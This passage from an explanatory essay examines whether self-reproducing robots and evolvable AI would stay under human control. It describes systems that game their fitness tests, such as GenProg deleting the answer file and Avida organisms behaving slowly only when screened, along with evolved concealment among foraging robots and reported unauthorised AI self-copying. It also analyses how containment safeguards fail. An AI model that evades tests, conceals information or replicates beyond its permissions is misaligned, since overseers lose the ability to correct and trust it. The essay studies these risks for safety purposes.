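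Each of the two robots produced one copy. A human operator chose every step and turn while the parent collected its modules, and judged by eye whether each module had docked. The separation was pre-programmed. The operator then drove the new seal through several turns to show that it could move independently, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether either copy could reproduce. The modules were ready-made, and the first seal made none of the five batteries, five microcontrollers, ten servo motors and 50 magnets in the second.

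The seal needed an operator in 2026, while the Cornell stack did not in 2005, but their tasks were different. The stack picked up its cubes from known positions, whereas the seal had to reach modules scattered around it, which is closer to what a robot would face outside a laboratory. Steering is also an easier problem to solve than making parts. Zhang and colleagues are already working on sensor-guided control, and camera-based controllers for robots have improved quickly, but a better controller would not help the seal make a battery. The ARE birth clinic got further than any of these systems in making parts, since it printed its robots' skeletons, although it could not make another birth clinic.

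### Robots at work in robot factories

Outside the laboratory, robots already help make robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used its own industrial arms for decades to build more of them. The most publicised case of 2026 is a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where UBTECH Robotics started producing humanoid robots on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts the plant's capacity at 10,000 robots a year.

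UBTECH describes the plant as "robots building robots", but its statement, reported in Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, gives its Cruzr robots a more modest role. They load and unload goods, stack them on pallets and carry materials. Final assembly relies on collaborative robot arms, power-assisted lifting equipment and rotating worktables. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that people still do part of the precision assembly and that no humanoid there builds another from start to finish. UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own, according to Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026).

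As Mixnews points out, the ten minutes in the headlines is the planned interval between one finished robot and the next, not the time it takes to build one, and many robots are on the line at once. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, so at full pace at least 24 would be under test at any moment. The factory could reach the annual figure of 10,000 robots without running continuously. At one every ten minutes, that would take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days.

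The robots are also less efficient than people. In January 2026 UBTECH said that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient, according to MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a German institute that studies China. Better robots will probably take over more of the factory jobs, but that would reduce the plant's need for human labour much more than its need for parts. Sözcü's report mentions motors, batteries, gearboxes, bearings, sensors and electronics that come from China's wider manufacturing network. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without that network would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantages.

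The company also says it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months, in a post that NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) quotes. The larger number is a design capacity that the plant has yet to demonstrate over a full year. Even if the plant reaches it, the increase will have come from human investment and larger orders to suppliers rather than from robots building more robots that can build. Those orders increase the deliveries in the import calculation.

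There is still a serious argument that closure will come without any single robot being self-sufficient. Industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, from mining equipment to chip plants, with people working at every stage. Taylor and Dorin observe that machines make nearly every component of an ordinary gadget, and that people are becoming less necessary in mining, transport and manufacturing. If automation eventually replaced people at every stage, the machines would together build copies of every machine in the group. No known law of nature rules this out, and progress in AI has made the information part more plausible than it was when Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020.

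But such a system would be an entire industrial economy, with mines, refineries and chip plants spread over many countries. It might grow exponentially and raise its own problems of control, but it could not escape from a laboratory or travel to the Moon in one spacecraft. A plague of foraging robots and Ellery's seed factory would both need closure on a far smaller scale.

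## Whether selection stays under human control

In a breeder scenario, people decide which robots leave offspring, whereas in an ecosystem scenario the variants that copy themselves best become common. A birth clinic or a shortage of chips can limit how many robots exist without determining which ones reproduce. Apart from Eiben's plans for other planets, most proposals for robot evolution start with people as the breeders, but the two sides disagree about whether people could keep that role.

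Biologists and philosophers argued about this in 2026, mainly with software in mind. Only some of their arguments carry over to machines with bodies.

### How a rare variant takes over

Suppose one robot in a million carries a mutation that makes it leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. Let p be the variant's share of the population. The ratio of variants to others, p / (1 − p), grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. It starts at about one to a million, so the variant makes up half the population after g generations, where

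1.1^g = 1,000,000, or g = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145

A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals in each generation becomes about a million times more common relative to them in 20 generations, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

| Variant's share of the population | Generations needed with 10% more copies | Generations needed with twice as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 13 |
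| 50% | 145 | 20 |
| 99% | 193 | 27 |

The variant with the small advantage stays below 1% of the population for two-thirds of the time it takes to become the majority. During that period, inspectors who looked at 20 robots at a time would usually miss it.

The calculation uses shares, so it applies equally to a growing population and to one kept at a constant size by a fixed supply of parts. It leaves out chance, which matters a great deal while a variant is rare. If ordinary robots leave one copy each on average, and the number varies at random, a single mutant with a 10% advantage has about an 82% probability of dying out before it can spread. For a mutant that leaves twice as many copies, the probability is about 20%. A small population would therefore lose most slightly better copiers by chance, although the same mutation may occur again.

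Bodies also take time to build, 12 hours each by Eiben's estimate. At that rate, 145 generations would take at least 73 days, even with enough birth clinics to build a whole generation at once. A single clinic building 100 robots per generation would need about 20 years.

### Does selection make machines selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this mechanism will eventually work against people. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the conditions mentions genes or living things. Hendrycks also points to the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes under selection. If copies resemble their parents accurately, it reduces to

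change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Hendrycks then needs two premises. One is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competing companies and armies will drop safety measures that slow them down. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. In his AI example, a company tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system not to get caught breaking it.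 The rival's system has more options, so it does better and more companies copy it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow. The Price equation applies whatever causes the covariance between a trait and reproduction. Selection can make robots more docile if people breed from the docile ones, and it is a reason for alarm only when robots that dodge the collection team leave more copies. Breeders have produced many obedient dogs, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from mating. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing.

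They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. An army could breed weapons for lethality, and some people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Applied to the robots in a birth clinic, their comparison gives a mixed result:

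| Respect | Fully Darwinian evolution | AI software, in Boudry and Friederich's account | Robots from a birth clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Blind and mostly small errors | Engineers who foresee some of the effects, often in large leaps | Mostly random mutation by a program |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Developers borrow features from many lineages | Usually from one or two parents |
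| What does the selecting | Survival and reproduction | Developers and customers | A fitness function that people wrote |

Evolved robots are closer than AI software to the Darwinian end in the first two rows. Nobody foresees what a random mutation will do to a robot's body. The domestication argument is therefore weaker for evolutionary robotics where it relies on engineers' understanding, and it depends almost entirely on the last row.

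### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry ask what would happen if AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life. They distinguish the breeder scenario from the ecosystem scenario. In the ecosystem scenario, they argue, copying for its own sake reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

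This does not require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding would stay under control. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape from the farmer. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which people rely on to stay in control. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, the same problem that Joy saw in resistant bacteria.

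If inspectors find and remove a share d of the copies in each generation, the variant with the 10% advantage multiplies by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − d), so it declines when d is more than about 9%. If they catch 15%, the factor is 0.935. But if a further mutation makes the variant half as easy to find, they catch only 7.5%, the factor rises to about 1.018, and the variant spreads. Inspectors can be far from perfect and still succeed, as long as inspection improves at least as fast as the variants become harder to detect.

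According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the April paper considers the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. It also acknowledges that self-improving systems still mostly run in closed test environments under human oversight, and that people still maintain AI systems. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could become a new major transition, but Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) replies that the trends it cites, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

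Müller and his co-authors say little about robots. They list embodied AI among the trends that could make AI evolvable, and AI-written code for robots among recent developments. Their detailed examples are prompts, models, coding agents and digital organisms, all of which a computer can copy very easily. They also stress that a system without a body can deceive and manipulate people. This broadens their warning about software, but they do not work out the analogy to a population of physical robots.

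Boudry answered in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in Quillette, then with a commentary in PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". He condensed the commentary from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which gives the fullest version of his answer. The April paper gave the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce further versions, as one example of AI moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that the agents' success depends on coding tests that people designed.

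The April paper also objected that nobody controls AI centrally, because thousands of users copy and modify freely available models. Boudry replies that these users are still acting as breeders, however many there are. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of dogs and crops. If some users select for addictive or malicious software, the harm comes from those users' intentions. As for intelligence, people have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control.

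The point about many breeders is sound, but it does little for people harmed by the malicious ones. The chess comparison is weaker. A chess program can act only on a board, so getting stronger gives it no new way to affect its operators. A robot bred to cross rough ground, find energy and keep going after damage would also be harder to catch or disable. In that respect it is more like the AI systems in the April paper than like a dairy cow.

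In his commentary, Boudry concedes it is plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or because someone releases them, and that they would be very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

On 2 July Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, called for precaution. They argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome because expert opinion on the outcome ranges as far as the collapse of society. They add that breeders can judge a complicated AI system only by its phenotype, meaning what it does in tests, and that such tests are poor at revealing rare disasters. They also cite reports that AI models have already copied themselves without authorisation. They had compared evolvable AI to the virus behind COVID-19, but they grant that the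 virus had already evolved in the wild, whereas evolvable AI may be only at its first steps.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by phenotype for thousands of years, knowing nothing of genetics. He objects that precaution also does harm, and blames it for slowing nuclear power and so prolonging deaths from air pollution. But he supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how close the danger was. A letter from Rana and Singh (2026), *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for measurable criteria for deciding when a system has crossed a risk threshold.

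Müller and his co-authors have the stronger argument about testing, and the problem is worse for robots than for software. Suppose a robot does something dangerous in one trial out of 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take one robot three weeks at one minute per trial. In an evolving population, they would have to repeat this for every new design. Dog breeders never ran such tests, but they worked with animals whose ancestors had lived with people for hundreds of generations, while a new robot body may have no such record.

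### Meeting the test and missing its purpose

People who control selection do so through a fitness function, which may reward something other than what they wanted. Peter Krčah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with a heavy top that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

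Other cases involve ordinary programs. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, reports that GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving changes to it, once produced a program that deleted the file containing the correct answers, after which the test gave every program a perfect score. When the fitness function limited processor use, GenProg produced a program that slept forever. In 1998 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brings landing aircraft to a stop. Some applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, though in reality it could have destroyed the aircraft.

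A physical robot can't exploit an arithmetic error in a simulator, but it can exploit accidental features of its surroundings. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, in real electronic hardware. One of the resulting circuits was in effect a radio receiver that picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. It would have failed in a room without them. The ARE robot that steered by the gaps between floor tiles also depended on its laboratory.

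These cases support the concern about maladaptation, in which robots do their task in harmful ways. They are much weaker evidence that people would lose control of selection. In every case the experimenters noticed the trick and could change the score and run the search again. Nothing had reproduced without them. The same mistake would be harder to undo in robots already working outdoors, particularly if their operators bred from whichever machines came back. Robots that took batteries from others would probably come back more often, so the operators would unknowingly select for theft.

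An experiment in Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, tested a breeder's veto directly. Charles Ofria, who helped to develop Avida, wanted to prevent his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he had the system test the mutant in isolation and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate started to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received the particular inputs used in the test.

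Ofria made the test's inputs random, like those in the main population. The organisms then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying. Some fast copiers behaved slowly during the test by chance, passed it, and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

Boudry and Friederich object to arguments from deception on the grounds that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. Avida's organisms had no aims and did not understand the test, yet a population that nobody wanted passed it. This does not give Boudry and Friederich the reason they ask for to expect the same in AI, since Ofria's organisms copied themselves and his test was crude. But EvoSphere's nursery would use a similar screen, and its robots could sense whether they were in the nursery or the arena. A controller that drove carefully on the nursery's floor and recklessly elsewhere would pass.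 Testing robots in varied places, including the arena, would help. Their slow reproduction would also help, because Avida can run through thousands of generations while a clinic is still building its first few hundred bodies.

### Robots that stopped giving away the food

In 2009, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller reported the best-known case of evolved concealment in robots. Groups of ten robots looked for food in an arena. Each robot could switch on a blue light and see the others' lights with a camera. Robots earned points for time spent at the food, but there was not enough room there for all ten.

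In the first generations the robots learned to find the food but flashed their lights at random. Because successful robots gathered around the food, most of the blue light came from there, and others evolved to follow the light. This brought more competitors to the food, so selection favoured robots that emitted less light near it. Over the generations the light became a poor guide to where the food was.

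The robots never stopped emitting light completely. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot gained less by keeping its light off. Eventually the advantage was too small for selection to remove new mutations that switched the light on, and the population kept a mixture of behaviours.

These robots mostly withheld information and did not send false signals, so "concealment" is a more accurate term than "lying", though news reports often called them liars. They concealed the information from each other, while the experimenters recorded every flash. The evolution took place in simulation, with a fixed population size and a fitness function that people had written, so this was a breeder scenario throughout. It still produced behaviour that nobody had asked for, because the scoring made the robots compete. The same thing could happen in a physical population whose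 robots compete for charging points, without any change in who controls reproduction.

Competition is also something that breeders can change. In 2011 Markus Waibel, Floreano and Keller evolved simulated robots that collected food and could either keep the reward or share it with their group. Sharing evolved when

r × b > c

where r measures how closely related the group's members are, b is the benefit to the others and c is the cost to the robot that shares. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives. Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own* contrasts such self-sacrifice with Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must protect its own existence.

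Whether selection produces selfishness, as Hendrycks assumes, therefore depends on how a population is organised. A breeder can make robots cooperate with each other by filling each work team with close relatives. That does not make them considerate towards people, who share none of their genes, and a team that cooperates could be harder to manage than robots that compete with each other.

### Tierra and Avida

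Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created around 1990, is the closest anyone has come to observing an ecosystem scenario in a machine. Its programs copy themselves in a computer's memory, and copying errors introduce mutations. Ray gave the programs no task and did not score them. They compete for memory and processor time, and the system deletes old or faulty ones when the memory fills up.

He started with a program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs evolved because they took less time to copy. Parasites of about 45 instructions then appeared, which had lost their copying instructions and used a neighbour's. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that hosts became immune and hyper-parasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Later, some programs came to depend on each other to reproduce, and cheats invaded these cooperating groups.

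Parasites could evolve in Tierra because the copying instructions were part of each program and could mutate like the rest. In most evolutionary robotics, a separate program copies the genotypes. The lamp robot cannot evolve a better way of copying itself, because none of its four weights affects the copying. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* similarly excludes several early transitions in the history of life from what such robots can model, because people design the replicator by hand. Decades of well-behaved experiments in evolutionary robotics are poor evidence that self-reproducing robots would behave well, because the genotypes in those experiments had no way to exploit the copying process.

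Avida lies between Ray's world and a breeding programme. Its organisms copy themselves, but each has its own protected memory, and people reward them with extra processor time for solving logic problems. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues used it to study how complicated functions evolve. The most difficult function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only that function. So people can steer self-copying organisms, at least while they control a resource the organisms need. Ofria's attempt to suppress faster copying in Avida shows the limits of that steering.

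Neither system provides much evidence about how likely a robot ecosystem is. A Tierra program needs only a little memory and processor time, which the computer supplies, and its parts are instructions that can never run short. The organisms also run on a simulated computer, so outside it they are only data. For physical robots, the nearest equivalent of a parasite would be a machine that took parts or building time from others. That is physically possible, but it requires robots that can build other robots. Tierra does show that once things copy themselves with variation and compete for limited supplies, cheating can arise from simple beginnings without anyone designing it.

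### Breeding machines with bodies

By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, the robots that engineers have evolved so far are more domesticated than any farm animal. Unlike an escaped dog, a robot that escaped from ARE's laboratory could not reproduce, because it would need the birth clinic. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues want to preserve this dependence by confining reproduction to a few centres.

People can control every birth and still lose some control over which robots become parents. Suppose one robot in EvoSphere's arena usually waits at the nursery door, where it meets many more partners than the robots working at the far end. It will have more offspring, and the population will gradually fill with robots that do the same. The clinic's operators could see this in their records and accept orders only from robots that had done enough work. They would then have to keep checking for robots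 that only appeared to be working.

Something like the ecosystem scenario has already run on real robots, though only their controllers evolved. In 2012 Nicolas Bredeche, Alan Winfield and two colleagues tested embodied evolution, in which robots pass genotypes to each other when they meet. They used 20 small wheeled robots and no fitness function. A genotype survived only if its robot came close enough to others to pass it on. Selection therefore worked as it would in an ecosystem, but the 20 bodies were fixed and an experimenter could switch them off.

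*Embodied artificial evolution* calls evolving physical systems artificial because people make the objects for a purpose and engineer how they reproduce and are selected. This describes how such a system starts. Whether it remains true depends on how much of the selection people leave to the robots' surroundings. Eiben's plan for another planet leaves most of it to the surroundings because nobody would be there to select the robots.

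People could also give up the breeder's role without any robot escaping. Language models already propose robot bodies and write the rewards that train their controllers, as in *RoboMoRe* and *LACE-CRAFT*. An engineer still sets the task and can reject the result, but software increasingly determines what counts as doing the task well. Hendrycks expects competition to push people towards this kind of delegation, and this part of his argument doesn't depend on machines being selfish. If a company could breed better robots by letting a model choose the parents, its rivals would have a reason to do the same. Boudry and Friederich would not call this blind evolution, because the model would select with some foresight, but people would have to trust its choices.

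## Whether limits on robot reproduction would hold

If people cannot be sure of choosing the right parents, they can still limit how many robots anyone builds, or stop changes from passing to the offspring. Ellery and Eiben proposed the fullest set of such limits, modelled on a navy's layered defence against aircraft, which uses fighter patrols far out, then missiles, then guns for whatever gets through. They intended the limits for exact replicators on the Moon, and some of the layers would be useless for robots that are supposed to vary.

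### A single production centre

Every robot in EvoSphere comes from the birth clinic, so shutting the clinic stops both population growth and evolution, although robots already outside keep working until they wear out. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues add that a central site lets people keep count of the robots and cap how many are built each day.

How much central production would hold back a project depends on what the robots are for. In 2019 Ellery and Eiben rejected it for the Moon because it would sacrifice exponential growth, but in 2021 Eiben and three co-authors put it first among their proposed controls. Eiben may not have changed his mind, since the two projects need very different numbers of robots. A clinic that takes 12 hours to build each robot makes about 730 a year, which is enough for a modest breeding programme but far too few for Ellery, who wants more than a million machines.

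Restricting robot reproduction to a clinic works as a safeguard only while the clinic cannot build another clinic. That is easy to guarantee in a laboratory, but an unattended colony on another planet would need spare parts for its clinic, and a clinic that can make all its own spare parts is nearly able to build a second clinic.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues think it conceivable but very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere, a possibility they call the "Jurassic Park scenario". A more ordinary failure is that nobody presses the switch, perhaps because the operators have grown fond of the robots, a mine depends on them for its income, or the first signs of trouble are ambiguous, as they probably will be.

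### Screening genotypes and newborn robots

Checking each genotype before the clinic builds anything takes only computing time. People can then test the finished robot before it leaves, which takes longer but can reveal problems that nobody would find in the genotype.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues also want simulations that forecast how a robot population will develop. They admit that present methods cannot produce such forecasts, and that forecasts may always miss some emergent behaviour, but they point out that weather and epidemic models are useful without being exact. The forecasts would need data from the robots, and a robot that stopped reporting would be harder to catch. They therefore suggest requiring every robot to carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight recorder.

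The robots could also be given suitable goals, such as not reproducing outside the centre, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *value loading*. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson suggests teaching robots values through many examples, as people teach children, while the philosopher Ryan Jenkins objects that the real world will always produce cases nobody prepared for. If the robots evolve, a goal stored in the genotype can also mutate, so someone would have to check that each newborn robot still had it.

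Screening also becomes less effective when dangerous robots that pass it can reproduce. Suppose a group of clinics builds 100 robots a day, one new design in 1,000 is dangerous, and the tests catch 95% of the dangerous ones. About one dangerous robot would pass every 200 days. If that robot becomes a parent, its offspring may inherit both the dangerous trait and whatever got it past the tests, in which case the 95% rate would no longer apply to them. Ofria's fast copiers in Avida spread this way. Operators would do better to vary the tests and retest every robot before allowing it to reproduce.

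### Withholding an ingredient

Ellery and Eiben's last line of defence is to cut off the salt from Earth or the asteroid metals mined on the Moon. Losing either supply would prevent the machines from making motors, among other things.

Withholding salt would soon stop a population from growing fast, even if the machines had hoarded some. If every machine builds two copies per generation, the next generation needs twice as much salt as went into all the machines built so far. A hidden store as large as everything used to date would last only half a generation. A population that had stopped growing could last much longer, because Ellery and Eiben's chemical scheme recovers many of its reagents, and machines that only replaced worn-out ones would need just enough salt to cover the losses.

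Whether a limit would hold also depends on where the robots are. Ellery and Eiben say the salt switch would not work on Mars. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) rules out both supply switches for a self-replicating probe sent to other stars, since nobody would be there to operate them.

On Earth, designers could make the machines depend on something artificial. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code for molecular nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend a single artificial fuel or artificial "vitamins" that exist in no natural environment. Processors would seem to qualify for robots of ordinary size, although people would lose control of the supply if a robot learned to salvage them from rubbish dumps, where they are common.

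### Fixed controllers

The neural circuits in Ellery's machines have fixed weights, so a machine cannot learn while it works. Ellery and Eiben would also let the machines receive messages but not send them to each other, which prevents them from pooling their computing power.

They acknowledge that printed circuits vary slightly, so the weights need fine adjustment after manufacture, and that the parts that allow this adjustment could also allow learning. A circuit that locked after a single adjustment might be a reasonable compromise.

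Fixed controllers are a much greater drawback for robots with varied bodies. Without the infancy stage of the Triangle of Life, in which new robots learn to control their bodies, most offspring would be clumsy or useless. Fixed controllers therefore suit exact replication, but even then they prevent change only within one machine's lifetime. The controller's weights are part of the description that each machine copies, so a copying error can alter them for every descendant.

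### A limit on generations

Most human body cells divide about 50 times and then stop, because the protective ends of their chromosomes, the telomeres, get shorter at each division. Ellery proposes a similar limit for self-reproducing machines. Each machine's memory has a tail of blank cells. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, and its offspring get tails of the same shortened length. A machine with no blank cells left cannot copy itself. With thirteen blank cells and two offspring per machine in each generation, one seed machine can grow into a population of at most 3^13, or about 1.6 million.

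The weak point is the number of offspring. Both offspring in a generation must get tails of the same length, so the machine needs a second counter that stops it after two. If every machine built three instead, the thirteen-generation limit would still hold, but the maximum population would be 4^13, or about 67 million. With ten offspring each, the maximum would be about 35 trillion. Ellery compares a faulty second counter to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells have switched on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, so they keep dividing.

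A machine that built only one copy per generation would not need the second counter. Ellery notes that it would take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13 to reach about 1.5 million machines. This safer design would still be faster if each machine built its copies one after the other, because 13 generations of two copies would take 26 building periods and 21 generations of one copy would take 21.

Ellery's backup is a computer virus stored in each machine, which activates if the machine starts a third copy. It overwrites the neural weights with ones that only reproduce their own values. Setting all the weights to zero would be simpler, but it would leave gaps in the circuits, and thin metal whiskers can grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus needs its own way of counting copies, since otherwise the fault that let the machine start a third copy could also keep the virus from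 activating.

A line of machines that inherited a broken counter would also have an advantage, because it would keep multiplying after the ordinary machines stopped at thirteen generations. Engineered limits on reproduction have a mixed record in living things too. Freitas and Merkle report only limited success for the "terminator" technology meant to keep genetically modified crops from spreading their genes.

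### Codes that correct copying errors

If a machine copied its description perfectly, its offspring could not inherit a counter broken by a copying error. Error-correcting codes come close to perfect copying by adding redundant bits that let the machine detect and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote.

Let N be the number of bits in the description and p the chance that any one bit is wrong after correction. A copy then contains N × p errors on average. For a description of a billion bits, the results are as follows:

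| Uncorrected errors per bit | Average errors per copy | Altered copies in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6, typical in spacecraft communications | 1,000 | All |
| 10^−9, routinely achievable in space systems | 1 | About 632,000 |
| 10^−12 | 0.001 | About 1,000 |
| 10^−15, Ellery and Eiben's target | 0.000001 | About 1 |

The error rates in the first, second and last rows come from Ellery and Eiben. Their target rate is ten million times lower than the 10^−8 they give for human DNA. Even at that rate, a million copies would include about one altered copy on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. If the alteration occurred early, many later machines would inherit it.

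Voting can in principle reach the target. Ellery and Eiben suggest storing five copies of the description and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, the vote fails only when at least three copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 10p³. An error rate of 10^−6 would therefore fall to about 10^−17. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the circuit that counts the votes would affect all five.

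Redundant copies take up little room on modern chips, but Ellery's machines would use magnetic core memory, the tiny magnetic rings of 1960s computers, because the Moon has the materials for it. Ellery puts its density at about one million bits per cubic metre. A billion bits would fill 1,000 cubic metres, and five copies would fill two Olympic swimming pools. The description would therefore have to be much shorter, which would also reduce errors. A description of ten million bits would have a hundredth as many errors as one of a billion.

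Most of the remaining errors would have little effect. A change to the last digit of a bracket's length, or to unused memory, makes no practical difference. If an error garbles the instructions for a motor or for the copying equipment, the resulting machine is probably unable to reproduce, as von Neumann expected, and the error disappears with it.

In rare cases, an error leaves the machine working and increases the number of its descendants. It might disable the generation counter or shorten a safety check that slows down copying. One such machine in a population of millions could be the ancestor of most later ones. An error in the correction circuits could be worse. If a machine lost enough of its protection to go from 10^−15 to 10^−9 errors per bit, its offspring would carry one new error each on average, and its line would start to evolve. Similarly, cancers that lose their DNA repair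 genes mutate 100 to 1,000 times faster than normal cells.

Designers could also try to ensure that any copying error disables the machine. The Foresight Guidelines advise encrypting a machine's description so that a single copying error scrambles all of it. Ellery and Eiben discuss a related possibility, a machine so brittle that all its mutants are sterile. Both ideas suit machines meant to copy themselves exactly, but they would defeat the purpose of Eiben's robots, which need working mutants in order to evolve.

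### Instructions from outside

In what Freitas and Merkle call the *broadcast architecture*, machines store no description of themselves, so they have none to copy wrongly. A central transmitter sends the building instructions, and the machines carry them out step by step. If the transmitter stops, the machines stop reproducing. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, where the machinery that makes proteins depends on messages from the nucleus. In one experiment, researchers blocked a single type of message and cut production of the protein it encodes by 98%.

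With this arrangement, machines receive their instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them on von Neumann's tape. A transmission error may spoil one offspring, but the next is built from the master copy again, so errors do not build up over generations. The arrangement also looks practical. At a million bits per second, sending a billion bits takes about 17 minutes, and one broadcast can serve every machine within range. Lunar machines would no longer need a warehouse of magnetic memory.

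Broadcasting the instructions for reproduction makes the whole population dependent on the transmitter. A mistake in the master copy would appear in all the offspring at once, and an intruder who took over the signal would control every robot, which is one reason the Foresight Guidelines recommend encryption. A machine with enough memory could also record the instructions and keep reproducing without the broadcast. The method is of little use where radio contact is poor or slow, as it would be for a probe many light years away.

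A robot that needs a continuous signal to keep running is also safer than one that runs until it receives an order to stop, because the order can't reach a robot whose radio is broken. The rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting competition that Freitas and Merkle cite, require each robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing the remote-control signal.

### How much protection the layers give together

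Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases should both fail only once in a million if their failures are unrelated. If a shared fault disables both once in 10,000 cases, the joint risk is about 100 times higher. Ellery and Eiben's generation counter and error-correcting codes depend on each other. The codes protect the counter from copying errors, but they are strong enough only for a population of about a million, and the counter is supposed to keep the population to that size. Ellery and Eiben note this circularity. A supply of salt that people control from Earth is more valuable as a backup because it does not depend on the machines' memory.

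They also consider a milder approach, in which the machines may learn and evolve but designers guide the process, for example by building a detailed fitness function into each replicator. They doubt that this would give full control, and they warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it offers "an illusion of control where there is none".

This warning is too strong as a general rule. Inspectors who miss most of what they are looking for can still keep a variant with a small advantage from spreading. The warning is right about people who take larger risks because they trust a safeguard. A team might release a self-replicating machine with an unreliable generation counter, but would probably not release one with no counter.

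Eiben, Ellers and colleagues are more hopeful. They think people could track a robot population like a parcel and halt it if it stopped serving human interests. Meaningful human control also requires someone who understands the process. Nobody does yet, but they suggest that research on evolving robots could provide that understanding. This is a reasonable argument for small experiments with a reproduction clinic and a shutdown switch, but a poor one for releasing robots first and learning from the result.

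### Proposals and law

Several proposals from the 2026 debate over evolvable AI would also affect robots. The strictest, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems, because imperfect control favours systems that escape it. They also propose treating variants of AI models as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

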